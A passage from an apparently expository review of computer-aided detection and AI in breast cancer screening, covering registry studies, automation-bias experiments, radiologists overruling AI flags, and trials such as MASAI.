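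The objection can't explain why Fenton's second study found a lower sensitivity at facilities with CAD than at those that never used it, though Levman suggested it might. Adding the same number of found cancers to the top and bottom of a fraction below one always makes the fraction larger. The bias can therefore shrink a gain to almost nothing but can't turn it into a loss, so the lower sensitivity must have some other cause, such as chance, different patients or CAD itself.

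Tumour size and stage avoid the problem. If CAD finds cancers one screening round early, they should be smaller and less advanced. In Fenton's second study, invasive tumours averaged 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after it. The share at stage 1 went from 60% to 58%, and the share that had not spread to the lymph nodes went from 73% to 74%. These figures show no sign of earlier diagnosis, but the test is not very sensitive, because diagnosing one cancer in eight a round earlier would change such averages only slightly.

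The other measure is the number of interval cancers, which should fall if CAD catches some tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. Lehman and colleagues counted 0.76 per 1,000 exams with CAD and 0.62 without. That difference could be due to chance, but a large reduction with CAD is unlikely, because the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, with CAD versus without, ran from 0.87 to 1.50.

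### Old software, new users and different women

Defenders of CAD had several other replies, and some carry more weight than others.

Fenton's first study used data from 1998 to 2002. The radiologist Michael Linver objected that even Fenton's second study described technology that had since improved a great deal. Yee, in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, quotes Linver as finding it hard to believe that the average radiologist did not benefit from the CAD of 2011. Lehman's study partly answers this objection because all its exams were digital, but its data ended in 2009. Any study with enough exams and follow-up will describe somewhat outdated software. Berry answered that companies should improve their software in experiments rather than on millions of women.

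Critics also said that the seven facilities in the first study were still learning to use CAD. According to Ridley's report, Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months hardly changed the results, and that there was no evidence that the effects faded with time. A learning period of 18 months would also matter because it would affect the women screened during it.

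Confounding is harder to dismiss. In the first study, radiologists read only 7% of the exams with CAD. Facilities that never adopted it had older patients with denser breasts and more experienced radiologists. This weakens the comparison between facilities with and without CAD, in which AUC was lower with CAD (0.871 versus 0.919) even after adjustment. But confounding is a much weaker explanation for the drop in specificity after seven facilities introduced CAD, because their patients and radiologists were similar before and after.

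Lehman's groups differed as well. About 83% of the exams with CAD were of non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those without. The researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, but facilities had not recorded breast density for 40% of the exams without CAD, compared with 14% of those with it. Dense tissue hides tumours, so a difference in density could produce a false difference in sensitivity. In all these studies, clinics decided whether to use CAD. A British randomised trial avoided that problem, but compared one reader with CAD to two readers.

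Matthew Gromet (2008) offered a direct rebuttal from a large practice in North Carolina. According to Imaging Technology News, his study compared 118,808 exams that one radiologist read with CAD to 112,413 that two radiologists read without it. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that sensitivity improved with only a small rise in recalls. Levman's review puts sensitivity with CAD nine points above that of a single reader without it.

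But the single reader in this comparison was the first of two. If the first radiologist missed a cancer and the second found it, researchers could count the miss. No second radiologist checked the exams read with CAD, so researchers could count a similar miss there only if the cancer turned up during follow-up. This makes the first reader look worse relative to the reader with CAD, and could account for part of the nine points. The bias runs in the opposite direction to the one Levman described.

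Some experts blamed the way radiologists used CAD. The FDA required radiologists to interpret the images before looking at the marks, but Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, told Yee that some looked at the marks first. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, warned radiologists not to dismiss a suspicious finding because CAD hadn't marked it. These experts may well be right, but misuse would explain the poor results without casting doubt on them, since a patient gets the accuracy of CAD as her radiologist actually uses it. Sequential studies enforce the proper order and record the radiologist's decisions before and after seeing the marks, so they may show what careful use can achieve rather than what happened in clinics, which the registries recorded.

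### Why so little help reached the patients

The most obvious problem was the number of false marks. Yeager's *In CAD We Trust* gives Nishikawa's calculation. Of 1,000 women who attend screening, about four have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of them. With a false mark on every second image and four images per exam, CAD makes about 2,000 false marks in those exams. Lehman and colleagues put the number at 2,000 to 4,000, optimistically assuming that CAD reveals the missed cancer.

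A radiologist who reads 2,000 exams a year would therefore see at least 4,000 false marks and perhaps two that point to an overlooked cancer. Someone who dismissed every mark on a spot that had not already worried them would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would get no benefit from CAD.

If a radiologist takes the marks more seriously and acts on just 1% of the false ones, each in a different woman, recalls rise by 20 to 40 per 1,000 exams. At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, they rose by 31. The same rate of false marks can therefore produce either pattern seen in the clinic studies, with more false alarms where radiologists respond to the marks and no change where they have learned to ignore them.

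Nishikawa told Yeager that radiologists also distrust CAD for not marking areas that look suspicious to them. Its designers trained it to find only cancer, so some of these omissions are correct. Nishikawa still believed reading with CAD was better than reading without it, and suggested clinics review all the cancers they had missed. They would almost certainly find some that CAD had marked, which would give radiologists a reason to take it seriously.

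Direct evidence shows that radiologists dismiss both correct and false marks. Khoo and colleagues saw this in seven of nine cases. A large reader study using images from the DMIST trial, cited by Lehman and colleagues, found that CAD neither improved nor worsened radiologists' interpretations. The share of correct flags that readers overrule (w in the earlier notation) was high for cancers they had not already noticed.

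Ignoring the marks would make CAD useless but harmless. A second explanation, which allows for harm, is that radiologists may search less carefully with CAD or take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Either would lower r, the share of CAD's misses that they catch. Taplin and colleagues found in a reader study that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, at least when the lesion contained no calcium. The radiologist Wendie Berg raised the same worry about clinics after Fenton's second study, telling Yee that radiologists might have stopped following up subtle masses as they should.

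CAD was better at finding specks of calcium than masses. These specks are often the only visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. If radiologists had come to rely on the software, we would expect them to find more DCIS and fewer invasive cancers. The figures from three studies do lean that way:

| Found per 1,000 exams | Invasive cancers, without CAD | With CAD | DCIS, without CAD | With CAD |
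|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues (2007) | 2.98 | 2.63 | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| Fenton and colleagues (2011) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 3.05 | 2.91 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

The fall in invasive cancers was significant only in the second study, and the rise in DCIS only in the third. The three studies also drew on overlapping networks of registries, so they are not fully independent. A decline over time in how many women have invasive cancer would produce the same fall in a before-and-after comparison. Less careful search is therefore a plausible explanation with some support from Taplin's experiment and the 107 radiologists, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that radiologists overrule correct marks.

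The two sides also disagreed about whether finding more DCIS is a benefit. Stephen Feig, a radiologist, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive, so finding it means catching cancer early. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, or that a later mammogram would catch them in time without CAD. The software can thus change which cancers a team finds without changing the team's sensitivity, and we cannot judge from accuracy figures alone whether patients are better off.

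Paying for CAD before there was good evidence from clinics made the problem slower to discover and harder to correct, though it did not make the software less accurate. Clinics had a financial reason to install CAD and none to withhold it from some patients for comparison. By 2012, 83% of screening exams in the registries that Lehman and colleagues used were digital mammograms read with CAD. Most of the country's radiologists were by then using the software, so they could not serve as a comparison group. Fenton argued in a 2015 editorial that Medicare should stop paying for CAD, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported.

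### CAD without a radiologist

In Freer and Ulissey's study, CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers, and the radiologists found 41 before seeing its marks. Based on these numbers, *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes the two as about equally accurate. Taken literally, this would suggest that the software could replace the radiologists.

It counts only one kind of error. Suppose a clinic let CAD decide alone by recalling every woman with a mark. If 2,000 false marks fell at random on 1,000 exams, about 86% of the exams would have at least one. With 4,000 false marks, about 98% would. Among the 10,000 screened women in the example, CAD alone would recall between 8,600 and 9,800 of the 9,940 who are healthy, while the readers recalled 895. Real marks are somewhat more clustered, but in the earlier reader study 82% of the exams without cancer had a mark, which suggests that the estimate is not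 far off.

CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers at a lenient threshold. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of marks, but the Texas study does not show how many of the cancers CAD would have marked at a threshold strict enough for screening. The registries do not show this either, because they recorded only what radiologists decided.

So CAD could not have worked alone, whether its uplift was 19.5% more cancers found, as in Texas, or zero, as in Lehman's study. Gerald Kolb, an executive at a women's health company, told Ridley that CAD was "always intended only to augment" the radiologist. Even at the lower number of marks, the radiologist's oversight added about 77 percentage points of specificity, and a study of uplift does not measure that contribution.

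The disappointing registry studies are equally weak evidence against letting a more accurate program read alone, because they measured how CAD's marks changed radiologists' decisions. Even a program that finds many cancers radiologists had overlooked will improve their results little if they dismiss most of its correct marks on those cancers. Neither Fenton's data nor Lehman's included the software's output for each exam, so the software's accuracy on its own can't be calculated from them.

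## Experiments on how reviewers correct and overrule an AI

Unlike the registries, experiments can record what the software showed for every exam, so researchers can count corrections and mistaken overrules separately. In some experiments, researchers have also deliberately shown readers incorrect output to see how often the readers accepted it.

### What arbitrators did with an AI's recalls

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports the arbitration experiment that accompanied the British test of Google's AI. The experiment involved 22 readers at two London screening services and used the stored exams of 45,602 women with 39 months of follow-up. One arm kept the decisions of the two original readers, and in the other the AI replaced the second reader.

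The 22 readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 exams under each service's usual rules. One service arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall. The pairs saw the mammograms, any earlier ones, the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

| | Two readers, before arbitration | After | Reader and AI, before arbitration | After |
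|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers that screening found | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The final results of the two arms were almost the same, well within the study's five-point margin. Before arbitration, the reader and the AI had together flagged about a third of the cancers that were found later, more than twice as many as two readers had, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

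The figures before arbitration count a woman as recalled if either the first reader or the AI wanted to recall her, so 65.4% is not the AI's own sensitivity. But the AI draws a box only when its score is above the recall threshold, and Warren and colleagues give the share of exams with at least one box. From their percentages we can work out roughly what happened to each group of cancers:

| | Screening found it | Interval cancer | Next screen found it | Total |
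|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 352 | 136 | 235 | 723 |
| AI flagged the exam | 332 | 37 | 68 | 437 |
| Arbitrators overruled the AI's flag | 13 | 28 | 52 | 93 |
| AI missed it, readers recalled the woman | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Final recalls | 325 | 12 | 19 | 356 |

The AI alone therefore had a sensitivity of about 60%. The readers made 12 corrections and 93 mistaken overrules, so the oversight value in sensitivity was minus 11 percentage points. The oversight value in specificity was positive, because the AI flagged 7.0% of the women without cancer and only 3.2% were recalled after the final decision. The readers spared about 1,700 women a false alarm, or 21 for each net cancer lost.

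Nearly all the losses were cancers that nobody had diagnosed at the time. The arbitrators overruled 80 of the AI's 105 correct flags on these cancers (76%) and 74% of its false alarms, so they could hardly tell these cancers from healthy tissue. They overruled only 4% of the AI's flags on cancers that screening had originally found. That is partly to be expected, since human readers had already recognised those cancers once.

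Distrust of the AI explains at most part of this, because these cancers are hard to recognise whoever flags them. The arbitrators also rejected 24 of the 36 cancers that only the first reader had flagged, and in the arm without AI they rejected more than half of the interval cancers that either reader had wanted to recall.

Of the 93 overruled cancers, 84 had a known location. The AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 of these, so a recall might not have led to the tumour. If none of those 36 women would have been diagnosed, the net loss from oversight falls from 81 cancers to 45, and the readers spared about 38 women a false alarm for each of the 45. In another 24 cases, however, the AI had boxed only the cancer, and the pair of readers still decided against recall.

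Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why readers overruled the AI on some cancers. Three-quarters of the overruled cancers had earlier mammograms for comparison, against about half of all the exams arbitrated in the AI arm. The AI does not use earlier images, and the readers may have dismissed its flag because they saw no change. False boxes may also have distracted them. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 each, compared with 0.52 for cancers in general. Another possible reason is that 93% of all the exams they arbitrated were of women without cancer.

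Oversight appears to help more when the AI is less accurate. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader for each exam was chosen at random to be either a radiologist or a commercial AI. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. After the radiologists reviewed the AI's readings, sensitivity rose from 83.6% for the AI alone to 85.2%, and specificity rose from 71.5% to 79.5%.

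Second readers corrected 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers, human or AI, had missed, and overruled only 13 of the first readers' 316 correct flags. Yet two radiologists together did better than the AI and a radiologist, reaching a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 83.6%. This AI was therefore not a good replacement for the first radiologist, even though reviewing its readings was worthwhile.

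### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

A reviewer can also fail by accepting wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In screening, its most dangerous form is passing over a cancer because the software did not mark it.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which 50 readers had shown no average change in sensitivity or specificity with early CAD. The researchers originally wanted to know how often readers catch the cancers that CAD misses, but the trial had included too few of these. They put together 60 exams, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had correctly marked only ten of the cancers, and had marked the wrong place in 11 and nothing in nine.

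Twenty readers from the earlier trial read this set with CAD and found 52% of the cancers. Because that was so few, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same exams without CAD, to check whether the cancers were too difficult to find.

| Share of correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
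| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible. Even with those six excluded, the readers with CAD found only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for the readers without it.

Because the second group came later, the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, as we would expect if the missing marks had reassured the readers.

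The readers had reason to find unmarked exams reassuring. In each set of the earlier trial, only one or two of the unmarked exams showed cancer, while six to 11 were healthy. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked exams showed cancer. Nobody had told the readers that CAD would do so much worse, and they kept relying on the absence of marks without noticing the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought CAD's marks were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

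In the reader study mentioned earlier, Taplin and colleagues (2006) had the same radiologists read with and without CAD, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain the results. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 19 radiologists read 341 exams twice, six months apart. Their overall sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year hardly changed, from 63.2% without CAD to 62% with it. For the cancers that CAD had not marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. This drop of 7.3 points is much smaller than the 25 points in the British comparison.

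In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how a modern AI affected screening readers, and tracked the readers' eyes. Ten British readers interpreted 60 exams without AI, then interpreted them again with it six weeks later. The researchers had chosen exams on which the AI often failed, including 14 cancers that it missed. On those 14, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six.

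When readers examined these cancers with AI, their eyes rested on 0.44 spots per second, compared with 0.47 without it. This change is probably too small to explain the whole drop. Alberdi and colleagues had already suspected a second mechanism, in which the reader sees the abnormality but decides it is harmless because the software has not marked it.

The readers' response to the AI's false alarms supports this. Their specificity on exams with false marks rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, although false marks might be expected to cause more false recalls. The program marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's exam with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on this exam without the AI, and only two did with it. The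 readers seem to have taken a low score as evidence against cancer.

The readers therefore became more willing to clear women in both groups. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so the change could partly reflect the order of the readings, which a crossover design would have balanced. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also notes that the readers had little experience with AI.

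Even if the AI caused the entire drop, the harm in a clinic depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose an AI flags 90% of cancers, and readers' catch rate for the other 10% falls from 71% to 39%. This lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 percentage points, but the AI still helps if its marks add more than that by leading readers to cancers they would otherwise miss. An experiment in which the AI misses 14 of 40 cancers shows how readers respond to its misses, but not whether readers in a clinic would do better without it.

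A study with a lower share of errors had a more favourable result. Hall (2025) reported in *Mammography Study* that twelve radiologists read 150 exams with and without a commercial AI, and that their AUC was 4% higher with it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that, with the AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer it missed would be in the rest of the breast.

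### Deliberately wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when software offers a verdict rather than a mark. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI would suggest a BI-RADS category, the standard American rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. There was no AI, and the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

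*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These drops are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging points out that the researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions. If the least experienced would have rated 60% correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 points of the drop came from the right suggestions raising it. Picking the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and advice has more influence when a radiologist is unsure.

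Experience offered more protection against AI errors in an experiment with brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both with and without AI.

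Time pressure may make the problem worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI. Their estimates improved on average with AI, but they abandoned correct judgments for wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. These mistakes were no more frequent under time pressure, but they appeared to be more severe. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the output.

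### Who benefits and who loses

An unchanged average can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial in which CAD had made no difference on average. Each of the trial's 50 readers had interpreted 180 exams, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without CAD. The researchers ranked the readers by how well they told cancer from healthy tissue without CAD, and ranked the cancers by how many readers had missed them.

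CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less accurate readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most accurate readers on the 15 hardest. That is about 32 more correct decisions in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, out of 3,000 decisions on exams with cancer, which explains why the trial had found no overall effect.

The researchers defined these groups after seeing the pattern, and the confidence interval for the loss runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The six readers were also chosen for their high scores without CAD, so they would tend to score a little lower the next time with or without it, though the researchers doubted that this mattered much. If the finding is right, CAD brought the best readers closer to the average on the cancers for which a service needs them most.

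In the earlier study of 19 radiologists, average sensitivity rose with CAD, but the change also varied widely between individuals. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that sensitivity rose for 17 of them, with relative increases of 11% to 88%. All 19 recalled more women, with increases of 5% to 94%. A hospital that knows only the average cannot predict how its own radiologists will use the software, or what it would lose by dismissing any one of them.

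### Helping readers to trust the AI selectively

Telling readers to trust an AI more leads them to overrule fewer of its correct flags but accept more of its false alarms, and telling them to trust it less does the reverse. To reduce both errors, readers need some way to tell when the AI is likely to be right.

One approach to reducing automation bias is to show radiologists when the AI is uncertain. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a study that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. Their framework sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group, for which it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment. Sensitivity was 61.7% for unaided reading, 73.3% with standard AI and over 90% with the framework.

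This is promising, but the test was far from screening conditions, since a third of the exams that unaided readers cleared showed cancer. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the conditions. If the AUC really did not change, the framework mainly made readers more likely to recall patients, and a small study could easily miss the resulting false alarms. Hall also does not report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong. Those results would show most directly whether automation bias fell.

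Sossavi and colleagues tested a simpler change. For a random half of the exams, they told the second reader whether the first reader was a person or the AI. Second readers corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI as after a radiologist, mostly because second readers rejected false alarms more often when they came from the AI. They rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, so the extra scrutiny helped most where the AI's errors were easy to recognise.

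Other proposals have less evidence behind them. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could backfire, since workers in the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment used good advice less when others could see how much they relied on it.

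Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommend training, standard reading procedures and explanations of the AI's output. But Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map, one kind of explanation, shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

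### Remove the reviewer or improve the collaboration?

Some people conclude from results like these that human review wastes what the AI finds. Their best evidence is the London experiment, in which the arbitrators discarded most of the AI's flags on cancers that surfaced later. Better training may not fix this, since the readers had already watched a video about the AI and worked through 100 practice cases with the answers. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), a physician's opinion piece, objects to radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork while they keep reading the images themselves, because cancers are missed in the reading.

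A less drastic version gives people and software separate tasks. Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight to recall, without arbitration, when the AI is very confident. The German workflow described earlier also divides the work by the AI's confidence. Reviewers can't overrule the AI on the exams it decides, or become complacent about them. But this works only if the AI's confidence is well founded, and the London experiment does not show how confident the AI was about the cancers the arbitrators rejected.

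Others reply that the readers and the AI worked together poorly in these experiments, and that this can improve. Only one of the 22 London readers had used AI before. The AI showed them boxes without a score or the type of abnormality, so a borderline flag looked the same as a near-certain one. Warren and colleagues propose adding both, letting the AI use earlier mammograms, and telling readers which women turned out to have cancer. Pesapane proposes that readers form their own opinion before opening the AI's output and record every disagreement, so that a department learns where its own tool fails.

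The London study tested none of these ideas, though they are sensible. Reading the images first is not a complete safeguard. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films before looking at the CAD marks, and those readers still missed more of the unmarked cancers.

Both camps tend to infer too much from the fact that people and software worked badly together. Whether the reviewers should go depends on how the AI does alone, and here the experiments point in different directions:

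| Sensitivity | People without AI | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift | Oversight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 68% | 33% | 52% | −16 | +19 |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.2% | −5.5 | +1.6 |
| Warren and colleagues | 48.0% | 60.4% | 49.2% | +1.2 | −11.2 |

The first row shows the clearest automation bias, yet the readers found many more cancers than CAD had marked correctly. A clinic with that software would have done better to stop using it than to dismiss its readers. The 33% counts only marks in the right place. Recalling every woman with a mark anywhere would have caught 70% of those with cancer, many of them because of a mark on healthy tissue. In the last row, the AI slightly helped the service as a whole, while human review lowered the AI's own sensitivity.

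Even that last row does not show that the readers should be removed, because the AI alone would have recalled more than twice as many healthy women as the team. A fairer test would raise the AI's threshold until it recalled only 3.2% of healthy women, as the team did, and then count the cancers it still flagged. If it flagged well over the team's 356 cancers and marked most of them in the right place, the case for letting it decide some exams alone would be much stronger. If it flagged fewer than 356, the arbitrators' judgment would have done more good than harm, despite the cancers missed because of it.

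## Trials in which radiologists kept reading with AI support

The London arbitrators worked on stored exams, so no woman's care depended on their decisions. Screening programmes have also tested assisted reading on live exams, where a recall leads to further tests and a missed cancer may later cause symptoms. These trials are the best evidence that radiologists can work well with software, but in every one at least one person still read each exam.

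### One reader with CAD against two readers

Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, tested whether one reader with early CAD could match two readers. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. About 29,000 women therefore had their films read both ways, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same cancers.

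Radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers with double reading and 198 with single reading plus CAD. They recalled 3.4% of women with double reading and 3.9% with single reading plus CAD, or about 50 more recalls per 10,000 women.

The 227 cancers appear to be those that at least one arrangement found. If so, both found 170, two readers alone found another 29, and the reader with CAD alone found another 28. The totals are nearly equal, at 199 and 198, but for about one cancer in four, detection depended on which arrangement was used. With only 57 such cancers, the results are compatible with a true difference of up to six or seven percentage points in either direction. The 227 exclude cancers that both arrangements missed, so the reported sensitivities of about 87% are probably too high.

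The British trial's result can be reconciled with the American registries, where CAD brought no clear gain. The registries compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it, but the trial had no group with a single unaided reader. The size of CAD's benefit in the trial therefore depends on how many cancers a second reader adds. The European panel's estimate of one extra cancer per 1,000 women would mean about 29 in the trial. A lone reader would then have found about 170 cancers, and CAD would have raised that by 16%. If the second reader added only five cancers, CAD raised detection by about 2%. Both increases are compatible with the trial and with the wide confidence interval from Pittsburgh.

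The readers' task also differed. American radiologists recalled about one woman in ten and added CAD to reading they already did alone. The British reader recalled far fewer women and used CAD in place of a second reader. A reader who needs strong evidence before recalling anyone may gain more from CAD, because a mark can be enough to change a borderline decision.

The trial does not support removing the remaining reader. Early CAD marked something on most healthy women's exams, so the recall rate was low (3.9%) because the reader dismissed most of those marks.

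### Fewer readings and more cancers found in Sweden

MASAI, the Swedish trial, tested a modern AI in both roles that software can play in assisted reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7 gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group's exams.

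The radiologists could see the score before they opened an exam. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. A label identified about the riskiest 1% of exams, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The researchers showed the score first so that radiologists would know how common cancer was among the exams in front of them, and would therefore recall fewer women from the low-risk group and overlook fewer cancers in the high-risk group. Readers in the VIPER study had responded in the same way when the share of cancers changed, and MASAI's designers tried to use this effect.

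Sixteen radiologists read the exams. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's exams to read, so the same people worked in both groups and differences in skill cannot easily explain the results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added two years of follow-up. The numbers of interval cancers below follow from their rates:

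| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings per exam | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers that screening found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The increase in cancers found had been 20% in the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls, though chance could also explain a change of this size.

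MASAI tested several changes at once. The radiologists had risk scores, marks and an instruction to recall the riskiest group, and most exams had one reader instead of two. The trial cannot show which of these changes produced the benefit, or whether one of them did harm that the others outweighed. It also took place in one region, with one make of mammography machine and an unusually low recall rate of about 2%.

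### Why interval cancers are a better test than cancers found

A screening arrangement that finds more cancers may be finding dangerous tumours early, or it may be finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. The number found also does not directly show how many were missed. If a service cut its second reader, its detection rate could rise because the AI's marks led to more slow-growing cancers being found, even while it missed more of the aggressive ones.

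Interval cancers reveal some of those misses. They are usually found through symptoms, so researchers learn about them even though no reader recalled the woman, which partly avoids the selective labels problem. They also matter more to patients, because tumours found between screens tend to grow faster.

Interval cancers are rare, so the MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in them, the margin its researchers had chosen. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial only just met the margin. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent at the time of the screen. No way of reading the images could have prevented these, and they dilute any difference between the groups.

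News of the trial often went further than this. The press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credits the AI with reducing later diagnoses by 12%, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) repeats the figure. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). All three differences favoured the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues reported them only descriptively. MASAI did not show a reduction in interval cancers, but it did show that a large increase was unlikely, which is valuable when radiologists do almost half as many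 readings.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the double-reading group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. By the end of follow-up, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the double-reading group had 355. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, and a gap of 65 is rather large for chance alone. Some women in the double-reading group probably still had undetected cancers.

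Levman's objection to the early CAD studies also applies here. If the double-reading group had 420 cancers as well, its sensitivity was 62% instead of 73.8%, and the AI-supported group's advantage was much larger than it looks. But if many of the 65 would never have caused symptoms, finding them did not help those women. The make-up of the 76 extra cancers is fairly encouraging, because 53 were invasive, most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of DCIS did not increase. Cancers that the AI group found early should be missing from its later results, so the next screening round could help settle the matter.

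### What MASAI leaves open about the last reader

The trial compared a group averaging 1.15 human readings per exam with one averaging 2.07, and it had no group with zero human readings. AJMC quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload and free them for other clinical tasks, and the evidence supports that use.

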